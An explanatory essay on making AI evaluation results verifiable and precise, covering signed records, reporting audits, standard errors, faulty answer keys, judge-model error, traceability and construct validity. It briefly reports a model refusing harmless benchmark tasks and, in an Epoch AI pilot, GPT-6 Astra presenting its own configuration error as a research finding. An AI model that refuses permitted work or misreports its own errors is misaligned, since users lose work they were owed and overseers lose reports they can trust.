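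A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of its SHA-256 hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who kept the hash of the November record can check whether today's file is the same.

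A forger who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature protects against this. The tester signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid one.

The tester could still change the record and sign it again. To rule this out, the tester can send the hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the record existed by then, and the tester can't get a November timestamp for a version written in December. If each new record also includes the hash of the one before it, nobody can remove or replace an old record without causing a mismatch with the hash in the next one.

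Hashes are also useful when the questions are secret. A tester can publish the hash of a test set before the test and release the questions years later, and readers can then confirm that nobody changed them in between. If the file has few possible contents, a reader could guess them by quickly hashing every possibility and comparing the results with the published hash. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, have only 1,024 possible combinations. The tester can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

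A record with a valid hash, signature and timestamp can still contain a false entry, because all three depend only on the file and not on what happened in the test. They would be just as valid if the tester had typed in 210.00 as the output for bill 7. The signature would make it harder for the tester to disown the false entry later, which may deter some people from making one.

These tools also do not reveal what a tester left out. If a company runs ten tests and signs only the best one, the record of that test is still intact. A timestamped plan, published beforehand and stating the number of runs, would make the omission easier to detect. Proving that the outputs came from the named model requires evidence from the run itself, such as hardware attestation.

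### A shared format for records

Even when testers keep good records, they store them in formats that don't match. Every Eval Ever is an attempt to fix this. It consists of a schema, which is a standard list of fields, and a public database of results that anyone can add to. Each run gets one file with four blocks of information:

- the source: who produced the result, and whether that was the model's developer or an independent party
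- the model, and how the tester reached it
- the settings
- the results: which metric, whether higher or lower is better, and how uncertain the score is

A fifth block, the item-level records, is optional and goes in a separate file. Software converts logs from three common harnesses into the format.

By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Contributors can't edit accepted records, and corrections are separate entries. When two results conflict, the database keeps both, as it does with the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B.

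The schema has few required fields because a strict one would shut out most existing results, so many records lack details. When each of the 31 formats counts equally, the model's name is present in 100% of records, the host in 27% and the temperature in 23%. When each result counts equally, the host is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of them. The schema works best for tests of a single model on text. The project doesn't run tests itself, so comparing records can reveal a discrepancy without revealing its cause.

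### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used this database in *Evaluation Cards* to examine how organisations report their results. They combined it with benchmark descriptions and model details, and chose what to display after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations.

They replace the usual "model, benchmark, score" with a path of five levels. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH becomes:

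| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

If another organisation reports GPT-5's score on a different part of MATH, that score gets a different path, so readers won't mistake the two scores for measurements of the same thing. The path identifies what a score measures but doesn't include the prompt or settings, which the rest of the record has to supply.

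In June 2026 the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the most basic information needed to repeat a test. For ordinary tests they required only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents they also required the evaluation plan and the limits. At least one required field was missing in 96.5% of the combinations, and none of the agent results included the evaluation plan or the limits.

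Developers' reports were the least complete. The collection had results from both the developer and an independent party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' results had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the independent results.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores were more than 5% apart. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

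The 0.0% describes what reached the database, which may be less than developers disclosed. If a developer stated the temperature in a PDF and the person who copied the score left it out, the field would count as missing. The 96.5% may be too high for the same reason. Independent results may lose fewer settings this way if more of them come straight from harness logs, which already contain the settings. However, a result with both fields could still lack its prompt, so the share of results that someone could repeat may be even smaller than 3.5%.

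The figure of 94 out of 181 is weaker evidence. The 5% threshold is the same for every test, regardless of sampling variation. On a test with 30 questions, two more right answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which can easily happen by chance. A gap that size on a test with thousands of questions would need another explanation. The 181 groups are also a small and unusual part of the collection. Of the roughly 900 pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% showed a gap of more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their software can confuse benchmarks with similar names, which would create false disagreements. The collection covers only language models, and English-language tests and the largest models are overrepresented. The audit is therefore good evidence that public results rarely come with enough information to repeat them, but not of how often the scores themselves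 are wrong.

### What evaluators should disclose

Several bodies have published voluntary advice on what evaluators should record and disclose. The advice differs mainly in how much it covers the evaluator as well as the test.

NIST's advice is the most technical. On 30 January 2026 it published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March. On 23 July, UK AISI announced the international network's best-practice document in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document builds on AI 800-2 and still cites the January draft. By December, NIST was consulting on another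 draft, on how to measure the difference AI makes to what people can do.

The International Network extends NIST's advice for independent evaluators by asking them to keep the full logs of the model and any judge model, the exact code version, and the settings with the reasons for choosing them. Much of this advice covers what to keep rather than what to publish. The Network also does not specify which entries an evaluator with little money should prioritize. Harnesses can log most settings and outputs automatically, so human checks of a judge model and repeated runs are more likely to be the expensive parts.

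ISED focuses on publication and sets out five things that evaluators should disclose at a minimum:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflicts of interest

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that evaluators report their expertise and background, how they were chosen, who paid them, what access they had to the model, how much time and computing power they had, and whether anyone reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, on disclosure rather than test quality, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources. They averaged 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, so readers could seldom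 tell who had an interest in the result.

### Reasons to withhold part of a record

The strongest reason to keep test questions secret is to prevent contamination. ISED suggests holding back a large proportion of the questions, because a developer can generate similar ones for training from even a published sample. NIST's testing programme uses unreleased data for the same reason. Once a test is out of use, the tester can still let outsiders check the reference answers by releasing them with the questions, outputs and scores.

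Privacy matters most when the test uses real documents. The building firm's bills may show home addresses and bank details, and medical records are far more sensitive. Blacking out these details can spoil the test, since a product can't extract a supplier's name that has been removed. Replacing them with invented names and numbers preserves the task, though the altered bills may be easier to read than the handwritten originals. The tester could instead let a few approved people inspect the originals under supervision.

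Companies may also want to protect trade secrets, such as a prompt or scaffold that took months to develop. A hash lets a company commit to a prompt without revealing it, and an auditor can later confirm that the company used that prompt. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to leave out the temperature or maximum answer length, which would tell a competitor very little.

Some content is dangerous to publish, such as correct answers to questions about making biological weapons, or prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards. ISED recommends deciding what to share based on who will receive it. The public would get a description of how the test was made and checked, perhaps with harmless examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more under suitable controls, and developers might need the full details to fix the weaknesses.

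These reasons apply mainly to questions, answers, prompts and outputs. They rarely justify withholding the model version, the date, the number of runs or the funder's name, which a tester can publish even if every question stays secret.

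## How precise is a measured accuracy?

The fictional testing firm correctly reported that the invoice reader got seven of ten bills right, but with ten other bills from the same building firm, the score could easily have been 50% or 90%. A score is more precise the less it would change if someone repeated the test with other questions, on another day or with another grader.

### The standard error

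Give each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. If the system gets a share $p$ of all such questions right in the long run, the average mark is $p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent marks add up, so the total of $n$ marks has a variance of $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is the total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error:

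$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Nobody knows the true $p$, so testers use the measured accuracy in its place. For a system that gets 90% of 500 questions right, the standard error is 1.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 2.6 points) either way, from 87.4% to 92.6%. If many testers each drew their own 500 questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

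| Questions | Standard error at 90% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | ±5.9 |
| 500 | 1.3 | ±2.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | ±1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | ±0.6 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

Suppose a rival scores 92% on another 500 questions. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 1.8 points. The rival's lead is therefore 2 points, plus or minus 3.5. The rival may well be better, but these results can't rule out that it is slightly worse. Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that some benchmark results lack error bars and that many comparisons don't account for uncertainty (*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the NIST centre that tests AI models).

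The formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 100%. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The formula gives 98% plus or minus 3.9 points, which goes past 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, runs from about 90% to 99.6%. For the seven bills out of ten, it runs from 40% to 89%.

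### Related questions

The standard error formula assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. If 500 invoices come from 50 suppliers, ten from each, a product that misreads one supplier's layout may get all ten of its invoices wrong. The test then contains less information than 500 unrelated invoices would. For groups of equal size $m$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

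where $\rho$ is the correlation between marks in the same group. With ten invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The interval widens from ±2.6 to ±4.4 points, as if the company had tested only about 180 unrelated invoices.

In *TheoPhysEval*, the model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web access but only 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues traced most of the gap to a set of linked problems, in which the model with web access made an early sign error and carried it through the rest.

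*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, includes related questions by design. Its 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 97.8%.

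Treating the 3,264 answers as independent gives an interval of about ±0.5 points, and treating the 544 questions as independent gives about ±1.2. Kelly and colleagues report ±1.5. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole families at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. Their interval is three times as wide as the first because repeated answers to the same question provide less information than answers to new questions.

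### Two systems on the same questions

Testing both systems on the same questions usually makes a comparison more precise. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between their scores. If the rival alone is right on $b$ questions and the first system alone is right on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

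Suppose the two systems score 90% and 92% on the same 500 invoices and mostly fail on the same ones. The rival alone is right on 12 invoices, and the first system alone is right on 2. The standard error of the difference then falls from 1.8 points to about 0.7. The rival's lead is 2 points plus or minus 1.5, which is fairly good evidence that the rival is better.

The gain depends on how much the failures overlap. If the two systems failed independently, they would disagree on about 82 of the 500 invoices, and the standard error would be 1.8 points again. Failures did overlap in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. This calculation requires item-level records for both systems, because the two totals don't show where the systems disagreed.

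### Answers that change between runs

Metrologists, who study measurement, distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup, and reproducible if another team gets it with its own.

Kelly and colleagues measured repeatability by calculating how often a model would get a question right four times out of four. With six recorded runs, of which $c$ were right, the chance that four runs picked at random are all right is

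$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

The chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all right is 1 if all six were right, 1/3 if five were, and 1/15 if four were. A stricter rate requires four right answers to each of the four variants in a family, 16 in all.

| Model | One run of a question | Four runs of a question | Four runs of all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
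| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly changed its results when asked the same question again. The fall to 92.4% comes mainly from variants it consistently got wrong. GPT-6 Luna was less consistent, but its repeated answers to a question weren't independent of each other. If each answer had an independent 74.8% chance of being right, it would have got only 31% of the questions right four times in a row. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it got right in only some runs.

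A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeatability alone is weak evidence of accuracy. But it matters to a business that runs the same task thousands of times. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure, partly because it refused 1.6% of the requests. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the tasks were harmless. Counting them as correct would have raised Claude's score on the strictest measure to 67.4%.

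These rates don't apply to ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had failed, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were collected. There is also no comparable figure for people. Four people each tried one question from every family once, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that stayed in the benchmark.

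For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested consistency over a longer period. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but a handful of cases were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer at all.

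A chatbot's answer may change between Sunday and Monday for reasons other than poor repeatability. The company may have updated the model, a web page that the chatbot relies on may have changed, or the right answer may have changed. Full Fact also found chatbots that kept giving an old policy or figure after it had changed.

Reproducibility is harder to achieve, because a second team may use a different harness, host or scoring rule. The two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B differed by 15 points because of the choice of harness, yet the interval around each score extends less than a point either way, since MMLU has about 14,000 questions. An interval calculated from one team's answers shows only how much the score would vary with that team's setup.

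### A fixed test or the wider class of questions

A score could change on a second test because the questions are different, because the system answers the same questions differently, or both. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-3, proposes statistical methods for separating these two causes. Whether a change of questions matters depends on what the score is supposed to describe. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider class of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*).

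Suppose question $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ of getting a right answer on any one run. The variance of a single mark then splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = W + B.$$

$W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and measures how much the answers to one question vary between runs. $B$ is the variance of the $p_i$ and measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. If a tester asks $n$ unrelated questions $R$ times each, the standard errors are

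$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nR}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nR}}.$$

For a score of 90% on 500 questions, $W$ and $B$ must add up to 0.09. If $W$ = 0.03 and $B$ = 0.06, one run gives an interval of ±1.5 points for benchmark accuracy and ±2.6 for generalized accuracy. Six runs narrow these to ±0.6 and ±2.2. More runs would bring the benchmark interval close to zero, but the generalized interval would stay above ±2.1 regardless of the number of runs. Full Fact's project has the same limit. Ten weeks of daily answers can show in detail how chatbots handle 22 questions, but 22 is a small sample for estimating how they handle civic questions in general.

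The invoice company's customers need the generalized accuracy because they will use the product on their own invoices. Someone who only wants to know whether an update changed the product's results on a fixed set of test invoices needs the benchmark accuracy. Evaluators often confuse the two. According to Future Ethics, a commentary site, AI 800-3 also criticises evaluators for calculating intervals with methods that don't match the metric they report.

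The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the system's ability $a_j$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i.$$

The statistician assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates everything together from the results of all the systems. This can estimate the uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods. It also estimates how difficult each question is, and a question that is strangely hard for good systems is worth checking for a faulty reference answer.

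These benefits depend on the statistical model's assumptions. If the questions come in related groups and the model leaves the groups out, its intervals will be too narrow. No statistical model can make up for a badly chosen sample.

### Errors in the reference answers

A larger test reduces random error but does nothing about a wrong answer key. Suppose 6% of the reference answers are wrong, and the grader marks a right answer to any of those questions as wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time, regardless of which answers in the key are faulty, will score

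$$0.94 \times 0.95 = 89.3\%.$$

If some of the system's wrong answers match errors in the answer key, the score rises by at most 0.3 points. On 10,000 questions the interval would be ±0.6 points, so the tester would confidently report an accuracy between 88.7% and 89.9%, far below the true 95%.

Errors in the answer key account for a larger share of a system's apparent mistakes as the system improves. With the same faulty key, a system that is right 80% of the time loses about 25 points, about 5 of them because of the key. A system that is right 99% of the time loses about 7 points, nearly 6 of them because of the key.

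An auditor could check a random sample of the reference answers and correct the score for the errors found, but the correction may be imprecise. If six of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. Dividing the measured 89.3% by the share of correct reference answers then gives a corrected accuracy between 92% and an impossible 102%. Finding and fixing the faulty answers is usually better than estimating their effect.

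*TheoPhysEval* is a recent example of how strong AI systems can reveal errors in a benchmark's answer key. Specialists supplied its 50 problems, which would typically have taken a world expert about a day or less without AI. Chandra and colleagues first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong than it had. After checking more closely and consulting the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to those problems, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions. Each correction raised Astra's measured accuracy by two percentage points.

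Rechecking the answer key only where a system disagrees with it can raise the system's score but never lower it, because the review skips questions on which the system and the key share the same mistake. The answers in *TheoPhysEval* were numbers that were hard to guess, so a shared wrong answer would require a shared error in the reasoning. That is unlikely for any one problem but possible, especially as some contributors had used AI tools to help with their solutions. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the answers marked right.

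Errors in an answer key are more likely to inflate a score when an AI system writes the key. If the tested system makes the same mistakes as the one that wrote the key, those mistakes count as correct answers. For example, if 6% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that matches the key on every question scores 100% but is right 94% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues audited their questions before publishing any results, and removed 115 (46%) of the 251 question families that had passed a test of whether people could solve them. The reasons included ambiguous questions, variants that changed the task, wrong reference answers and problems with automatic grading. The paper doesn't report how many families had wrong reference answers, so the 46% is not an error rate for the answer key. But it suggests how much faulty material even a benchmark of simple questions can contain if nobody audits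 it this closely.

### Errors by judge models

When an AI model grades the answers, its mistakes add another error. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

$$ap + b(1-p).$$

Suppose a judge accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 93.6%, while one that is right 60% of the time scores 62.8%. The judge understates the first system's accuracy, overstates the second's, and shrinks the gap between them from 35 points to 30.8. If people grade a random sample of the same answers, the tester can estimate the judge's rates $a$ and $b$ and correct the score, with the same loss of precision as when correcting for a faulty key.

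In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Kelly and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review one failed answer for each of 1,492 combinations of model and question. It flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right or defensible, or about 0.3% of all answers. That is reassuring, but the review covered only answers that Gemini had rejected, so it couldn't show how many wrong answers Gemini had accepted.

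Kelly and colleagues also used Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon to label the causes of the failures. The two models assigned the same cause 84% of the time. This agreement is encouraging, especially because the models come from different companies, but both could make the same mistakes. Both were also among the models tested. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that using one company's model for grading could favour that company's other models, although two OpenAI models scored highest.

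Chandra and colleagues avoided judge models by rewriting their problems so that every answer was a number or a list of numbers that a program could check. This replaced one source of error with a smaller one. After the final runs, they discovered that two problems had more than one right answer, depending on the convention used, and they allowed for the conventions they had seen. A third problem was hard to convert to a number, and it was the only one that no system solved. This approach isn't available for open-ended tasks such as summarising a contract, and Keller and colleagues list the validation of judge models among the open questions of AI measurement.

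### How a weighing scale gets its authority

A customer who buys a kilogram of apples doesn't have to take the grocer's word for the weight. The grocer checks the scale with a test weight. A calibration laboratory has compared that weight with its own, and a national measurement institute has compared the laboratory's weight with a national standard for the kilogram. Metrological traceability is a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations like this one, linking a result to a recognised reference.

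Each link adds some uncertainty. With made-up figures, the scale might contribute 2 grams, the grocer's test weight 0.5 grams and the laboratory's weight 0.05 grams. If the errors are independent, the total is

$$\sqrt{2^2+0.5^2+0.05^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ grams}.$$

Nearly all of it comes from the grocer's scale, so a better national standard would make no difference to the customer.

*Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters) sets out NIST's policy. Traceability is a property of a result, not of an instrument, so a laboratory can't claim it merely because NIST once calibrated its equipment. The provider of a result must document the chain of calibrations behind it, and the user must judge whether the claim of traceability holds. The policy also warns that a traceable result is not necessarily fit for its purpose, just as a grocer's scale that is good enough for apples may not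 be precise enough for saffron.

### What a chain could look like for AI

For the invoice reader, one chain of comparisons could run through the reference answers. The tester compares the product's output with totals that two clerks have typed in. An accountant then checks a sample of the clerks' totals against the suppliers' own ledgers, the closest thing to a final authority on the invoiced amounts. At each step, someone records how often the two sets of totals differ. If the clerks are wrong on one invoice in 200, the tester can include that error rate in the uncertainty of the score.

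A second check could cover the test harness. Before every test, the tester could run an unchanging copy of an open model through the harness and compare the result with the model's known score. This would immediately reveal a discrepancy like the one between two harnesses that gave the same model 63.7% and 48.8%.

*The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the UK's institute, NPL, argues that national institutes could apply their experience with traceability to the whole life of an AI system. They could supply quality-assured benchmark datasets based on calibrated measurements, and they are independent of the companies whose systems they would test. The paper also acknowledges that metrology is slow because it is thorough, that the institutes have far less money and staff than the large technology companies, and that others should probably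 do the continuing checks on whether products meet the rules. NPL has an interest in the argument because it plans to offer AI testing as a service, but acknowledging these limits makes its case more credible.

In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard guide to measurement uncertainty deals with quantities, such as mass. A classifier instead returns a category, such as "forest" or "atrial fibrillation". Categories like these have no order, so their uncertainty can't be expressed as a range such as "plus or minus 2".

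They propose that a classifier should report a probability for every possible category. A program that sorts invoices might return 80% for building materials, 15% for tools and 5% for travel. These probabilities would do the job that a range of plausible values does for a weight, and a later calculation could take them into account. Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty behind such a prediction:

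- errors in the training data, including wrong labels
- inputs that don't contain enough information to settle the category
- the choice of one type of model over another
- the fitting of the model to the training data
- measurement errors in the new input

The proposal concerns the uncertainty of a single prediction, whereas the standard error measures the uncertainty of an accuracy rate over many predictions. A tester can connect the two by checking whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The framework suits classifiers with a fixed list of categories, but it is less clear how to apply it to a chatbot, which can phrase an answer in many ways.

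### Is there anything to trace accuracy to?

Unlike mass, which is measured in kilograms, correctness has no unit, so an AI system's accuracy may seem impossible to trace to anything.

The lack of such a unit is not a good reason to give up on traceability, because the definition of traceability doesn't require one. NIST's policy allows traceability to the international system of units or to other specified standards. Laboratories also already use reference materials for categories. A reference material is a substance, uniform and stable enough for its purpose, with established properties that laboratories can check their methods against. Possolo and colleagues note that these properties can be qualitative, such as the identity of a substance or a biological species. A laboratory that identifies species can test itself on a sample whose species is established. An AI system that classifies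 images can be tested in much the same way, on images whose contents are established.

The comparison with reference materials works best where a more reliable method can establish the right category, as when a biopsy settles what a scan shows. For some of Full Fact's questions, such as whether an answer on voter ID is balanced, the most reliable method available is the careful judgement of several people. A tester can document that judgement and measure how often the judges disagree, but cannot check it against anything more reliable.

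Models can learn the answers to a published test, a problem that doesn't arise with the metal weights used to check scales. NIST puts expiry dates on its certificates for standard reference materials and sometimes revises the certificates. In 2019, for example, it reissued a 1999 certificate for a type of cast iron after re-evaluating the uncertainties of the certified values. Test sets could have expiry dates and revised certificates too. *TheoPhysEval* would already need both, because its contributors corrected several solutions during the evaluation and the answer to one problem appeared in the literature soon after the experiments ended.

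Even a current certificate would cover only the answers to the questions in the set. For example, it could establish that the total on each of 500 invoices is right to the cent, but not that those invoices resemble the ones a building firm receives.

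## Does the test measure what the claim is about?

Suppose a financial adviser scored 96% on her licensing exam and offers this as proof that she is good with clients. The exam had hundreds of questions, two examiners marked every paper, and anyone can look up the result. But the questions were about tax rules, so her score doesn't show whether she listens or can explain a pension in plain words.

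Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The licensing exam may have high construct validity as a test of tax knowledge but low validity as a test of skill with clients, so a score can support a claim about tax knowledge without supporting one about skill with clients. Adding more tax questions would make the score more precise, but it would not make it a better measure of skill with clients.

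Psychologists developed the idea to deal with things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They look for several kinds of evidence, which for the adviser would include:

- content validity: whether the exam covers all the important parts of working with clients
- ecological validity: how closely the exam resembles a real meeting
- predictive validity: whether people with higher scores later do better with clients
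- convergent and discriminant validity: whether the scores agree with other measures of skill with clients, and don't simply follow something else, such as reading speed

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, discarded papers that were clearly off the subject. 29 experts then sorted the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

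The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims about the results.

| Feature | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes its questions only from easily available data | 12.3% |
| Picks at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
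| Gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compares the models with people | 32.4% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The 53.4% is the share of papers that offered any evidence, including the makers' arguments that their design reflected what users want. The share with good evidence may be much lower. Nearly half of the definitions were also contested. For example, "harmlessness" has no agreed meaning.

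These percentages are approximate, so a difference of a few points between two rows means little. Two experts independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything since 2024. It is still good evidence that weak links between tests and claims were common in academic work.

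Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability, and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. If the questions come from an older dataset, explain its weaknesses.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors that models make.
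8. Explain why the test is a valid measure.

About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a strict format, so a model could solve the problem and still lose marks for formatting. An exact-match test would likewise fail an invoice reader that finds the right total but writes "1.240,00" instead of "1,240.00". Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately.

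Their example for the third is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score doesn't predict how it will handle large numbers.

They also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. Its makers also described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning". A high score is weaker evidence of that, because solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic.

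### A test on one employer's work

A test can get closer to its claim by using the actual work. In November 2026, Epoch AI published results from testing six models on tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index ranks models by overall strength but doesn't measure whether any of them is good enough for a particular job.

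*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the scoring used in an earlier round, in October. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. At that level, a manager would reject the work or send it back. The score doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements.

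The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

Some of the failures would be hard to catch with an automatic grader. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying. A program that checked only whether the report contained a finding and a number would have passed the report.

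Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores are better than results like these because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. An overall index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone.

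Epoch AI is a research organisation, and a law firm or a hospital would have different tasks and standards from those in its test. The test has only eleven tasks. If they all counted equally, changing one result from complete success to complete failure would lower the average by nine points. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. That makes sense for a test of what AI cannot do yet, but it means the average understates how much of the organisation's work AI can do.

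Other collections of real work cover different fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. Astra's lead may be real in those fields, but it doesn't show which model is better at work in general.

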